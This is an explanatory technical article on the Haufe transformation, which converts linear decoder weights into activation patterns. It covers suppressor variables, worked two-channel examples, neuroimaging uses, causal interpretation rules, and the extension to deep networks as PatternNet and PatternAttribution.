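# The Haufe transformation: from linear decoder weights to activation patterns

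## Why decoder weights mislead, and the formula that corrects them

The Haufe transformation converts the weights of a linear decoder, a model that predicts a target from a weighted sum of measurements, into numbers that describe where and how strongly the decoded quantity appears in the data. The formula comes from brain imaging, where Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) introduced it in *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, published in *NeuroImage* in February 2014. They showed that a measurement can receive a large weight while carrying no information about the target, and proved that a matrix product is enough to correct the interpretation. Other researchers have since applied the idea to bone imaging and to individual neurons in deep image networks.

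In neuroscience the measurements are usually voltages at electrodes on the scalp (electroencephalography, or EEG) or the activity of small cubes of brain tissue, called voxels, in functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). Call each of them a channel, and collect the readings of all $M$ channels at one moment in a vector $x$. A linear decoder multiplies each reading by a weight and adds up the results:

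$$\hat{s} = w^\top x = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_Mx_M$$

Training sets the weights so that the output $\hat{s}$ follows a target, such as whether a person is imagining moving their left or right hand. Combining channels helps because noise shared by several channels can cancel in the sum.

A channel can have a large decoder weight even if it does not vary with the task. The weights are easy to misread because there is one per channel, so a researcher can draw them on a picture of the head, where they look just like a conventional brain map. A conventional map relates each channel to the task separately, so a bright spot on it does mean that the channel varies with the task. Misreading the weights does not affect a brain–computer interface, which only has to produce the right output. Haufe and colleagues contrast this with surgery, where a surgeon who relied on a weight map to decide where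 to cut could remove tissue unrelated to the function in question and overlook tissue that is involved in it.

### A large weight on a channel without signal

Their simplest example has two channels:

$$x_1 = s + d, \qquad x_2 = d$$

Here $s$ is the signal, the part of the data that varies with the target, and $d$ is a distractor, structured activity such as a heartbeat that is unrelated to the target but overlaps with the signal. The best weights are $(1, -1)$, since $x_1 - x_2 = s$ recovers the signal exactly. Both channels get weights of the same size, even though channel 2 does not contain $s$. Training has worked correctly, because a decoder without channel 2 would do worse. *Recipes for the linear analysis of EEG* (2005) uses the same pair of equations to show the benefit of subtracting one electrode from another. Haufe and colleagues used them to warn about interpreting the weights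 of a trained decoder.

The sign of a weight is no more informative than its size. If the distractor enters channel 1 with a minus sign, so that $x_1 = s - d$, the best weights become $(1, 1)$, although channel 2 still contains no signal.

Statisticians call a measurement like $x_2$ a suppressor variable. On its own, it carries no information about the target, but it improves prediction by cancelling a distractor. The concept is much older than brain decoding, and *Scrutinizing XAI using linear ground-truth data with suppressor variables* (2021) cites work on it from 1941. Haufe, Wilming and colleagues give a medical example in *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2026). Suppose a disease depends on blood pressure but not on age, while normal blood pressure does depend on age. A good model will use age to correct the blood pressure reading, and someone who inspects its weights may wrongly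 conclude that age predicts the disease.

A suppressor is also different from a confounder, though the two are easily confused. Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues (2023) distinguish them by causal structure in *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables*. A confounder influences both the target and another measurement, so it is associated with the target, though perhaps only in the data at hand. A suppressor influences the other measurement but has no association with the target.

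Something similar happens in real recordings. McFarland (2013), in *Characterizing multivariate decoding models based on correlated EEG spectral features*, describes a person using an EEG-driven spelling device. The decoder had two inputs from one electrode, the voltage when a stimulus appeared and the voltage 240 milliseconds later. Alone, the early voltage explained 0.4% of the variance in the target and the later one 7.3%. Together they explained 55.9%, with weights of −0.155 and 0.171. The brain can hardly have responded to the stimulus the instant it appeared. The most likely explanation, which McFarland gives, is that the decoder subtracted the early voltage as a baseline.

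### An example with the numbers worked out

In the two-channel case the offending weight is at least no larger than the legitimate one. Haufe and colleagues' next example removes that comfort. Two classes of trials occur equally often, and within each class the two channels follow a Gaussian distribution. The class means are $(1.5, 0)$ and $(-1.5, 0)$, so the classes differ in channel 1 and not at all in channel 2. Within each class the covariance matrix is

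$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1.02 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}$$

The diagonal entries are the variances of the two channels, and the off-diagonal entry is their covariance. For classes like these, linear discriminant analysis (LDA) gives the best possible decoder, with weights $\Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the class means. Here the weights are proportional to $(1, 2)$, so the channel without class information gets twice the weight of the channel with it.

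The reason is that the two channels covary within each class. When channel 2 rises by one unit, channel 1 falls by two on average ($-0.30/0.15 = -2$). Adding twice channel 2 to channel 1 therefore removes the part of channel 1's noise that is predictable from channel 2. The gap between the class means stays at 3, while the variance within each class drops from 1.02 to 0.42. A threshold at zero would misclassify about 7% of trials using channel 1 alone and about 1% using the weighted sum. In the sample that Haufe and colleagues drew, the correlation with the class label was 0.83 for channel 1, 0.04 for channel 2 and 0.92 for the decoder.

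To correct the weights, multiply them by the covariance of the data as a whole. The data covariance $\Sigma_x$ includes the spread between the two classes as well as the spread within them, which adds $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the variance of channel 1:

$$\Sigma_x w = \begin{pmatrix} 3.27 & -0.30 \\ -0.30 & 0.15 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 2 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 2.67 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

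Dividing by the variance of the decoder's output, also 2.67, gives $(1, 0)$, which correctly places all of the signal in channel 1.

The zero does not depend on the particular numbers in the example. Wilming and colleagues solved the general two-channel Gaussian problem in which only channel 1 carries the signal. If the noise in the channels has standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$ and correlation $c$, the best weights are proportional to $(1, -c\,s_1/s_2)$. The weight on channel 2, the suppressor, can be arbitrarily large if $s_2$ is small enough, but multiplying the weights by the covariance still gives that channel exactly zero.

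A channel that contains signal can also get zero weight. Suppose the class means differ by $(1, 0.5)$ and the within-class covariance has ones on the diagonal and 0.5 off it. The LDA weights are then proportional to $(1, 0)$. Channel 2 contains signal half as strong as channel 1's, but it gets no weight because it adds nothing once channel 1 is available, so a surgeon relying on the weights would miss the tissue there.

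### Filters and patterns

The confusion comes from treating two kinds of model as one. A forward model expresses the data as a function of the underlying quantity. In the linear case with a single quantity, it is $x = a s + \varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is everything else in the recording. Haufe and colleagues call the vector $a$ an activation pattern, or pattern for short. Each entry gives the strength and sign with which the quantity appears in that channel. A backward model expresses the underlying quantity as a function of the data, as in $\hat{s} = w^\top x$. Decoders are backward models, and their weight vector $w$ is a filter that extracts the quantity from the data.

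A filter has to pick up the signal and block everything else. If it only had to pick up the signal, the best filter would point in the same direction as the signal's pattern. To block a strong distractor, the filter has to turn towards a right angle with the distractor's pattern. The final weights are a compromise, and no one can tell from a single weight whether it serves to pick up the signal or to block a distractor. In the worked example, the filter $(1, 2)$ and the signal's pattern $(1, 0)$ are 63 degrees apart.

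A decoder's accuracy shows whether the target can be decoded, and its activation pattern shows where the decoded quantity appears in the data. Neither shows whether the brain uses that activity.

### The theorem and where it comes from

The general result covers decoders with several outputs. Let a decoder produce $K$ outputs, $\hat{s} = W^\top x$, where each column of the $M \times K$ matrix $W$ is the filter for one output. Assume that every channel has mean zero (if not, subtract the mean) and that no output is a linear combination of the others. Haufe and colleagues then look for a forward model $x = A\hat{s} + \varepsilon$ whose residual $\varepsilon$ is uncorrelated with all the outputs. Their theorem is that exactly one such model exists, with

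$$A = \Sigma_x W \Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$$

Here $\Sigma_x$ is the $M \times M$ covariance matrix of the data and $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$ is the $K \times K$ covariance matrix of the decoder's outputs. Each column of $A$ is the pattern for one output.

The quickest way to the formula is to run a regression in the opposite direction from the decoder. Take the outputs $\hat{s}$ as given and ask which $A$ best predicts the data from them in the least-squares sense. Least squares always leaves a residual that is uncorrelated with the predictors, so

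$$E[(x - A\hat{s})\,\hat{s}^\top] = 0, \quad\text{that is,}\quad E[x\hat{s}^\top] = A\,\Sigma_{\hat{s}}$$

where $E$ stands for the average over samples. But $\hat{s}$ is itself $W^\top x$, which makes the left-hand side $E[xx^\top]W = \Sigma_x W$. Multiplying both sides by $\Sigma_{\hat{s}}^{-1}$ gives the theorem.

Parra, Alvino and colleagues (2002) had already used the single-output form of this regression in *Linear Spatial Integration for Single-Trial Detection in Encephalography*. They computed $a = Xy/(y^\top y)$, where the columns of $X$ are the recordings and $y$ contains the decoder's outputs. They called the result a "sensor projection" and compared it with known anatomy, for example to check that a decoder of button presses was picking up activity from the motor areas. Haufe and colleagues credit the 2005 *Recipes* paper with the regression approach and show that it leads to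 their formula. They added the general theorem and the argument that the untransformed weights should not be used as maps.

For a single output the formula shrinks to

$$a = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(x, \hat{s})}{\mathrm{Var}(\hat{s})}$$

The pattern is the covariance of each channel with the decoder's output, up to a common scale, and computing it requires no matrix inversion. *Frame-invariant topological representations of trabecular bone microarchitecture for strength prediction* (2025) applies the formula to a model of bone strength. It describes each entry as the slope from regressing one feature on the model's score, and warns that this slope is not a causal effect. The short form also greatly reduces computation. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* uses it on the about 80,000 distinct connections among 400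 brain regions. Their full covariance matrix would have more than six billion entries, while their covariance with one predicted score has only about 80,000.

When a decoder has as many independent outputs as channels, $A$ is the inverse of $W^\top$. With fewer outputs, $W^\top$ has no inverse, and the usual substitute, the pseudoinverse, does not give the pattern. For a single output, it only rescales the filter, so $(1, 2)$ would become $(0.2, 0.4)$, with the same misleading relative weights.

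### What uniqueness does and does not guarantee

The data can be written as $b\hat{s}$ plus a remainder for any vector $b$, but the remainder is uncorrelated with the output $\hat{s}$ in every channel only if $b$ is the pattern. With any other vector, $b\hat{s}$ accounts for too much or too little of the data in at least one channel, and the remainder there still correlates with the output. In the worked example, using the pattern leaves the remainder $(-2x_2, x_2)$, which has zero correlation with the output $x_1 + 2x_2$.

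The pattern is unique for a given decoder, but that does not make the decoder a good one. Suppose someone used the filter $(1, 0)$ on the same data, reading only channel 1. The pattern would be $(3.27, -0.30)/3.27$, or about $(1, -0.09)$. Channel 2 now has a nonzero entry, although the classes do not differ there and the decoder gives it no weight. The entry correctly describes the decoder's output, which still contains noise that channel 2 shares, but it is wrong as a description of the class difference. Haufe and colleagues warn that noise left in the output gives noise channels nonzero entries in the pattern, and they advise checking a decoder's accuracy before interpreting its pattern. Parra and colleagues had given a similar warning about their projection, which shows all activity that correlates with the output, whatever its source.

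A more serious objection is to the common use of the formula to explain how a decoder makes its predictions. The weights affect the pattern only through the decoder's outputs, so two decoders that make the same predictions have the same pattern, even if they reach those predictions differently. *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* (2023) trained two decoders to predict people's age from 2,600 brain scans, forcing the weights to zero outside a chosen region. One decoder could use only a box around the ventricles, the brain's fluid-filled cavities, and the other only a single hemisphere. Both still predicted well, with average errors within 6% of an unrestricted decoder's. Their patterns looked very similar, and neither showed that large parts of the brain had played no role in the prediction.

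The researchers conclude that the transformation should not be used to explain how a decoder reaches its predictions. That seems right, and it doesn't contradict the theorem, which is about where the output appears in the data. To find out which channels a decoder uses, one has to look at the filter, because the decoder uses exactly those channels with nonzero weights, for whatever purpose.

### The pattern and the mean difference

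For the most common decoders, the formula reduces to a simple covariance between the data and the target. A decoder fitted by ordinary least squares to a target $y$ has the filter $w = \Sigma_x^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$. Multiplying by $\Sigma_x$ cancels the inverse and leaves a pattern proportional to $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)$. With two classes, that covariance is proportional to the mean difference $\mu_+ - \mu_-$, the average of the data with the target present minus the average with it absent.

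For LDA, too, the pattern points along the difference between the class means. The LDA filter uses the within-class covariance $\Sigma$, while the formula uses the total covariance $\Sigma_x$, but the extra term in $\Sigma_x$ only adds a multiple of the mean difference to the product. In the worked example, the mean difference is $(3, 0)$, which gives the direction of the pattern $(1, 0)$ without training a decoder.

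Haufe and colleagues acknowledge that, although such a decoder improves the prediction of the target, its pattern provides no more information than a channel-by-channel analysis would. *From ERPs to MVPA Using the Amsterdam Decoding and Modeling Toolbox (ADAM)* likewise states that the toolbox's patterns are equivalent to the map of the difference between the classes, and recommends them partly as a sanity check on the analysis.

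The equivalence is only approximate for other decoders. Ridge regression, which penalizes large weights, replaces $\Sigma_x^{-1}$ with $(\Sigma_x + \lambda I)^{-1}$, where $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty and $I$ is the identity matrix. The matrices no longer cancel, so the pattern is a mean difference that has been shrunk, most strongly in directions of low variance. As $\lambda$ grows, the pattern approaches a multiple of $\Sigma_x(\mu_+ - \mu_-)$, which in the worked example is again about $(1, -0.09)$ after rescaling. A heavy enough penalty therefore gives the suppressor a small nonzero value in the pattern.

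With logistic regression, the pattern may not be proportional to the channels' covariances with the class label, but for a different reason. Fitting without a penalty gives weights for which each channel has the same covariance with the predicted probability as with the label. The pattern uses each channel's covariance with the weighted sum instead, and the probability is a nonlinear function of that sum. The discrepancy disappears with plenty of data and Gaussian classes of equal covariance, because logistic regression then finds the same direction as LDA.

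The formula is most clearly useful with methods that have no target, since averaging the trials does nearly the same job when there are classes to average. Independent component analysis, for example, splits a recording into sources that are as statistically independent as possible, without labels that say when each source is active. The covariance between the method's output and the channels still gives the map. The same is true when a trained decoder is applied to new, unlabelled recordings.

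However one obtains the map, it consists of covariances, not correlations. When $x_1 = s + d$, a stronger distractor lowers the correlation between channel 1 and the signal but leaves the covariance unchanged. Covariance is therefore the better guide to how much signal a channel contains. However, a large artefact, such as an eye movement, that happens to correlate slightly with the task can produce a bigger covariance than a faint brain response that follows the task closely. In that situation, Haufe and colleagues consider it reasonable to look at correlations instead.

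### When the weights can be read directly

For a single output, the pattern is proportional to $\Sigma_x w$, so the filter $w$ and the pattern point in the same direction exactly when $w$ is an eigenvector of the data covariance $\Sigma_x$. Every filter meets this condition if the channels are uncorrelated and have equal variance.

Haufe and colleagues mention only the lack of correlation between channels, which is not quite enough to make the filter match the pattern. If two uncorrelated channels have variances 9 and 1, the filter $(1, 3)$ has the pattern $(9, 3)$, up to scale. With uncorrelated channels, the pattern keeps the filter's zeros and signs but can rank the channels differently. Rescaling every channel to the same variance would prevent this change in ranking.

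It would not solve the problem of correlated channels, which are common in brain recordings. The head blurs electrical activity on its way to the scalp, so neighbouring electrodes pick up much the same sources, and the signals of neighbouring voxels overlap too. One can transform the data to make the channels uncorrelated, but each new channel is then a mixture of the old ones and no longer corresponds to a place on the head.

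Training a sparse decoder, one with few nonzero weights, does not help locate the signal either. Haufe and colleagues point out that a sparse filter can extract a signal present in many channels, and that extracting a signal confined to one channel can require weights on many. In their simulated 64-channel recordings, the weights of sparse filters still pointed to places without signal. They argue that if sparsity is a reasonable assumption about the brain, it should be imposed on the pattern instead of the filter.

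## Tests on simulated data and brain recordings

Simulated data give the most direct test of the formula, because the experimenter knows which channels contain the signal. Haufe and colleagues generated 100 datasets of 1,000 samples each, with 64 artificial channels arranged in an 8 × 8 grid. The data were a mixture of 10% signal, 60% distractor and 30% noise, and the noise was correlated differently in every dataset. Both the signal and the distractor appeared in the upper left corner of the grid. The signal also appeared in the lower left, and the distractor in the upper right. The signal followed a class label of +1 or −1, with some random variation.

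On each dataset they trained three logistic-regression decoders to predict the label. The first had no penalty on its weights. The second had an L1 penalty, which penalizes the absolute size of the weights and sets many to exactly zero. The third had an L2 penalty, which penalizes their squared size and shrinks them all. The table gives the correlation of each map with the true map of the signal, where 1 would be perfect recovery.

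| Map | Correlation with the true map |
|---|---|
| Filter, no penalty | 0.44 |
| Filter, L1 penalty | 0.65 |
| Filter, L2 penalty | 0.76 |
| Correlation of each channel with the label | 0.87 |
| Covariance of each channel with the label | 0.96–0.99 |
| Patterns from all three decoders | 0.96–0.99 |

Every filter had large weights in the upper right corner, which contained no signal. These weights recurred across datasets, so a significance test would have found them significant. Such a test only determines whether a weight differs from zero, and these weights do because the decoder uses them to cancel the distractor.

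The patterns did no better than the covariance of each channel with the label, which requires no decoder. This was expected from their equivalence with the mean difference. The test was also favourable, since the data followed a linear forward model exactly and the distractor was independent of the label. In a companion test without labels, where no such covariance map could be computed, the patterns from independent component analysis also closely resembled the true map.

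The correlation map scored lower because it barely showed the signal in the upper left corner, although the signal was as strong there as in the lower left. The distractor overlapped with the signal in the upper left, which lowers a channel's correlation with the label but not its covariance.

### How penalties change the weights

The penalized filters looked more like the true map, but this does not make them safe to interpret. A strong L2 penalty pushes the filter towards the covariance of each channel with the target. In ridge regression, the filter is close to $\mathrm{Cov}(x, y)/\lambda$ when the penalty $\lambda$ is much larger than the entries of $\Sigma_x$.

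For the two-channel example with the filter $(1, 2)$, the ridge filter is proportional to $(0.15 + \lambda,\ 0.30)$. Setting $\lambda = 1$ gives about $(1, 0.26)$, so the suppressor's weight drops from twice the signal channel's weight to about a quarter of it. The weights now better show which channel contains the signal, but the decoder cancels less noise, and its error rate rises from about 1% to about 5%. With little data, a well-chosen penalty can also improve the decoder, and Haufe and colleagues recommend one in that case. The pattern then improves because the decoder's output is more accurate, regardless of how the weights look.

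An L1 penalty gives a channel zero weight when it adds too little to the channels already in use, even if it picks up the signal. If ten neighbouring electrodes pick up the same source, the decoder may keep only one or two of them. All ten reappear in the pattern, which has a nonzero entry for every channel that covaries with the output. *Interpreting encoding and decoding models* (Kriegeskorte and Douglas, 2018) describes a similar effect in brain imaging, where the fitting procedure may select one of two almost equally informative voxels and drop the other, and the choice depends partly on the penalty.

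Regressing the channels on the decoder's output with an L1 penalty on the slopes can make the pattern itself sparse. With a single output, the penalty moves every slope towards zero by the same amount and sets the smallest ones to zero. In the simulation, these sparse patterns scored slightly but not significantly lower than the ordinary ones, and slightly higher when there were fewer samples.

### Recordings without a known answer

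Haufe and colleagues also analysed an EEG recording of a man who sat in a parked car for five minutes with his eyes closed. They used a method that searches for weighted sums of the 59 electrode signals with a strong rhythm in the alpha band (8–13 Hz), and kept the five strongest components. For each component, they tested how well a single electrical source in the brain could account for the pattern, then did the same for the filter.

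A single source reproduced each pattern with a correlation of 0.96–0.98. Two of the sources lay in central areas and three towards the back of the head, which fits the known resting rhythms of the motor and visual systems. For the filters, the correlations were only 0.27–0.56, and the best-fitting sources lay at the surface of the brain. They would have been in the skull or the skin if the search had extended that far. Haufe and colleagues stress that fitting a source to a filter is a conceptual mistake, which they made on purpose as a demonstration.

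Their other recording came from an anaesthetized macaque, with an electrode in the primary visual cortex and fMRI of the tissue around it. They looked for two filters, one for the electrical activity and one for the voxels, whose outputs correlated as strongly as possible. Even in the filters, the largest weights were where earlier work would suggest, near the electrode and at high frequencies about five seconds before the fMRI response. The patterns were smoother and easier to relate to physiology. The voxel pattern followed the layers of the cortex and faded quickly across them, and the time course peaked at about 5 seconds and dipped at about 15, like the blood-flow response in other studies. They compared the filters and patterns by eye, without a score like the one for the EEG sources.

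The EEG result is the stronger of the two because the physics of how electrical activity spreads through the head is known. The map of a single source must therefore have a certain shape, and the patterns had that shape. Agreement with known anatomy is weaker evidence because it gives little guidance when a map highlights an unexpected region.

Recordings can also show whether a map recurs across datasets. Haufe and colleagues report that filters often differ considerably between datasets from the same person in the same session, while the patterns remain fairly stable. *Lifestyle and Transcriptional Signatures Associated with Ethnicity/Race-Related Variations in the Functional Connectome* compares patterns from two separate groups of people and finds a correlation of 0.73 between the regional maps. Such agreement rules out a chance result in one dataset, but it doesn't rule out a bias common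 to both.

### Use in neuroimaging

The paper by Haufe and colleagues won *NeuroImage*'s award for the best single paper of 2014. Grootswagers, Wardle and Carlson (2016) included the transformation in *Decoding dynamic brain patterns from evoked responses*, a tutorial on magnetoencephalography (MEG), which records the magnetic fields produced by brain activity. Their example data came from 20 volunteers who looked at pictures of animate and inanimate objects. The activation patterns of a decoder that distinguished the two categories pointed to the back of the head 100 milliseconds after a picture appeared and to the sides at 300 milliseconds, as expected from the order in which visual areas process an image. The raw weights showed this progression less clearly.

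Grootswagers and colleagues state in their tutorial that nonzero values in a pattern imply information about the class. That claim is too strong for an imperfect decoder, though they add that patterns should be interpreted cautiously when decoding performance is low.

This caution applies to Yadav, Romero and colleagues (2026), in *Spatiotemporal Decoding of Explore-Exploit Decisions in the Human Brain*. They recorded MEG from 28 adults who repeatedly chose between familiar pictures with a known record of rewards and new ones that might be better. They computed patterns with MNE-Python, an open-source package for EEG and MEG analysis, and used them to compare brain regions over time. The patterns appeared first in visual cortex, at about 150–200 milliseconds, then in frontal and temporal regions from about 250 milliseconds.

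However, the decoder that separated exploratory choices from safe ones had an average AUC of only about 0.55–0.58. AUC is the probability that a decoder ranks a random trial of one kind above a random trial of the other, so 0.5 is chance. The decoder for whether a choice had paid off reached 0.65–0.70, which makes its patterns more trustworthy. Yadav and colleagues also averaged the absolute values of the pattern entries, which are positive even when the entries are pure noise.

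Buianova and Pat (2026), in *Exploring the link between body physiology and cognition*, predicted a general score of cognitive ability from 317 bodily measures in over 30,000 people. The predictions correlated at 0.40 with the actual scores. Their model was a nonlinear combination of decision trees, so it had no weight vector to transform. They instead used the idea behind the single-output formula and correlated each measure with the model's prediction. They chose correlations because these suit measures in different units. Fat in the thigh muscles had the strongest negative correlations, at −0.41 to −0.44, and the height of the lumbar vertebrae had one of the strongest positive ones, at 0.43.

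*Sequential neural dynamics underlie unconscious integration and conscious perception of visual stimuli* uses the regression form of the transformation to track the activation patterns of EEG decoders over time.

### How often the weights mislead

Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda (2018), in *Interpreting weight maps in terms of cognitive or clinical neuroscience*, objected that the published examples of misleading weights all had weak signals. They tested a wider range of signals on a resting recording from 38 electrodes implanted in a patient with epilepsy. They divided the recording into trials of two invented conditions and added an artificial response to one condition, varying the response's strength and the number of electrodes that received it. This gave them real noise and a signal whose location they knew.

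They trained two linear classifiers, a support vector machine and a sparse method that could drop whole electrodes. Electrodes without the added response ranked too high only when the response was weak, and they seldom reached the top ten. When the response was strong and spread over many electrodes, the support vector machine's weights were a good guide to it.

Testing each electrode separately also produced false positives when the response was strong. Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda suggest that their statistical correction was too lenient. It limits the share of false results among the significant ones, so its threshold loosens as more electrodes reach significance. A channel-by-channel map, and by extension a pattern, still needs careful statistics.

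These results are compatible with those of Haufe and colleagues, who showed only that weights can mislead. The two simulations differ in the noise. Haufe and colleagues included a distractor with six times the signal's share of the data, while Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda placed their response without regard to the structure of the noise. A researcher with a new recording does not know which situation applies, and Schrouff and Mourão-Miranda acknowledge that finding out is not straightforward. This uncertainty is a good reason to compute the pattern anyway, since doing so takes almost no effort.

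### Patterns do not show what the decoder uses

A pattern can highlight regions that the decoder ignores, as the two age decoders showed. This happens because the filter affects the pattern only through the decoder's predictions.

When the true ages are available, they can replace the predictions. The method in *A Lightweight Generative Model for Interpretable Subject-level Prediction* regresses the brain scans on true age to get a map $w_G$, estimates the covariance $C$ of the remaining variation, and computes the filter from the map as $w_D = C^{-1}w_G$. The map shows the effect of age on the brain, and the filter shows how the model combines voxels to predict age.

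The objection also applies to the bodily measures, which Buianova and Pat present as "feature importance". Fat in the left and right front thigh muscles had correlations of −0.44 and −0.43 with the predicted score. If the two measures are nearly interchangeable, both would correlate strongly with the prediction even if the model used only one. To find out whether the model depends on a measure, one would have to remove or scramble it.

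### What follows about causes

Weichwald, Meyer and colleagues (2015), in *Causal interpretation rules for encoding and decoding models in neuroimaging*, worked out which causal conclusions forward and backward models support. These conclusions depend on whether the experiment studies a stimulus or a response. If the experimenter chooses the stimulus at random, nothing in the subject's brain can have caused the choice, so a channel that varies with the stimulus must be affected by it. If a channel varies with a response, such as a movement, its activity may have caused the response, or some unmeasured process may have caused both.

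A decoder alone can't show whether a stimulus affects a channel. A suppressor channel helps to decode a stimulus that doesn't affect it, while a channel that only passes on another channel's activity adds nothing to the decoder even though the stimulus affects it.

More follows from the two models together, and Weichwald and colleagues note that the Haufe transformation makes it easy to have both. They require all variables to be jointly Gaussian, because otherwise a channel can be uncorrelated with the condition and still depend on it. They also assume that no two causal influences cancel exactly. For an optimal decoder without a penalty, their rules then come down to whether a channel's pattern entry and filter weight are zero:

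| Pattern entry | Filter weight | If the condition is a stimulus | If the condition is a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nonzero | Nonzero | It affects the channel, directly or indirectly | The channel may be a cause |
| Nonzero | Zero | It affects the channel only indirectly | The channel is not a direct cause |
| Zero | Nonzero | It does not affect the channel, which helps to cancel other activity | The channel is not a cause, but helps to cancel other activity |
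| Zero | Zero | It does not affect the channel, which does not help either | The channel is not a cause and does not help either |

The suppressor with filter weight 2 and pattern entry 0 belongs in the third row. "Indirectly" means through other measured channels, so adding a channel to the recording can change which row a channel belongs in. With real data, deciding whether a value is zero requires a statistical test, and zeros produced by an L1 penalty do not replace this test.

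Weichwald and colleagues used nonlinear models of both kinds to apply the rules to EEG from 18 men, whom they had instructed either to rest or to plan a reaching movement. They concluded that the instruction affected rhythms in some higher areas, including the anterior cingulate cortex, only through other cortical activity.

Correlated brain processes also limit what the maps can show. If two processes tend to occur together, the map for one will also highlight the channels of the other. Haufe and colleagues point out that most methods, including forward models, cannot separate them. Decoding both processes at once may not solve the problem. As Kriegeskorte and Douglas observe, the weights of a forward model also depend on which other predictors it includes, unless the predictors are uncorrelated.

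Sometimes the experimenter can prevent the correlation. The volunteers in the MEG tutorial pressed one button for animate objects and another for inanimate ones. If the assignment had been fixed, a decoder could have picked up the finger movement instead of the object, and its pattern would have included motor activity. Grootswagers and colleagues avoided this by swapping the buttons between blocks of trials.

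## PatternNet and PatternAttribution: patterns for deep image networks

A deep image network consists largely of linear decoders. Each neuron computes a weighted sum of its inputs, usually followed by a simple nonlinear step, so its weights can mislead in the same way as a brain decoder's. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017), presented at a machine learning conference in 2018, extended the Haufe transformation to such networks. Sven Dähne co-wrote both this paper and the original one on brain imaging.

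Nobody knows the correct explanation for a large network, so researchers had often judged explanation methods by whether the pictures looked convincing. For a linear model, which is the simplest neural network, the correct explanation is known. If a method explains a linear model incorrectly, the paper argues, there is little reason to trust it on a network with millions of weights.

### What the popular methods get wrong

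For their test, Kindermans and colleagues used the two-channel example with the filter $w = (1, -1)$ and the pattern $a = (1, 0)$. They distinguish three things that an explanation might show:

- The function is the computation that the model performs. For a linear model, this is the filter $w$.
- The signal is the part of the input that produced the output $y$. Here it is $ay = (y, 0)$.
- The attribution is the contribution of each part of the signal to the output. It is $w \odot a\,y$, where $\odot$ means multiplying element by element, and here it is also $(y, 0)$.

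The gradient, which measures how the output changes when each input changes slightly, equals $w$ for a linear model. It describes the function correctly but does not show the signal. DeConvNet and Guided BackProp are meant to show the signal, but they differ from the gradient only in how they treat nonlinear steps. A linear model has none, so they also return $(1, -1)$.

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) is meant to show the attribution. For a linear model, its basic rule multiplies each weight by its input, which gives $(s + d, -d)$. The distractor cancels when the two scores are added, which gives the correct output $s$, but it remains in the individual scores, so channel 2 gets $-d$ although it contains no signal. Kindermans and colleagues blame this for the noisy look of LRP's heat maps.

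### Estimating the signal of one neuron

The correct pattern has to come from data. To compare ways of estimating it, Kindermans and colleagues introduced a quality measure, $\rho$. Let $y = w^\top x$ be a neuron's weighted sum and $S(x)$ an estimate of the signal in its input. The remainder $x - S(x)$ is then the estimated distractor, and it should contain no information about $y$. The measure is

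$$\rho(S) = 1 - \max_v\, \mathrm{corr}\big(w^\top x,\; v^\top (x - S(x))\big)$$

where $v$ is the weight vector that best predicts the neuron's output from the remainder. A value of 1 means that no linear decoder can recover anything about the output from what the estimate left out. A value of 0 means that the output can still be predicted perfectly.

They considered four estimators:

| Estimator | Estimated signal | Assumption |
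|---|---|---|
| Identity | $x$ | The whole input is signal, as in LRP's basic rule |
| Filter | $w\,y/(w^\top w)$ | The signal points along the weights, as in DeConvNet and Guided BackProp |
| Linear | $a\,y$, with $a = \mathrm{Cov}(x, y)/\mathrm{Var}(y)$ | The signal is proportional to the output |
| Two-component | $a_+y$ if $y > 0$, otherwise $a_-y$ | The signal has one pattern for positive outputs and another for negative ones |

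The linear estimator is the Haufe transformation for a single output. The two-component estimator adapts this to the rectified linear unit (ReLU), the nonlinear step in many networks, which passes on positive values and replaces negative ones with zero. When the weighted sum is negative, the ReLU outputs zero regardless of how much distractor the sum contains. Training therefore pushes the weights to cancel distractors only on inputs with positive sums, and a pattern averaged over all inputs would mix the positive and negative cases.

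Requiring the signal estimate to have the same covariance with the output as the data, separately for positive and negative outputs, gives

$$a_+ = \frac{E_+[xy] - E_+[x]\,E[y]}{w^\top E_+[xy] - w^\top E_+[x]\,E[y]}$$

Here $E_+$ is the average over inputs with a positive sum, and $E$ is the average over all inputs. The denominator scales the pattern so that $w^\top a_+ = 1$, so the estimated signal reproduces the neuron's output exactly. If the sum is always positive, the formula reduces to the linear pattern.

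Kindermans and colleagues state that this estimator also solves the two-channel example, but that is true only if the distractor averages zero. If it averages 1 and the signal is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the formula gives $(2.5, 1.5)$, which wrongly attributes signal to the suppressor channel. Subtracting each channel's mean first restores $(1, 0)$. The condition matters in deep networks because the inputs to later layers have passed through ReLUs and so have positive averages.

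### From single neurons to a map

To compute a gradient, a program starts at the output and works backwards through the layers. At each active neuron it multiplies the incoming value by the neuron's weights and passes the results to the neuron's inputs. PatternNet does the same with $a_+$ in place of the weights and produces an estimate of the signal in the original image's colours. PatternAttribution uses $w \odot a_+$ instead and produces a heat map of contributions. Once the patterns are available, each explanation takes only one backward pass.

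Kindermans and colleagues tested the idea on VGG-16, an image classifier with 13 convolutional layers followed by three dense layers. Each neuron in a convolutional layer responds to a small region of the layer's input, while each neuron in a dense layer receives all outputs of the layer before. The researchers fitted the patterns on half of the training images in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and the vectors $v$ on the other half. They then measured $\rho$ on 50,000 further images.

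Random directions removed almost none of the correlation. The filters removed some of it in the first layer but much less in higher layers, and overall did little better than random directions. This is good evidence that the weights of neurons in a deep network do not show what the neurons detect. The linear and two-component estimators removed far more. They did about equally well in all but one convolutional layer, and the two-component estimator did best in the dense layers.

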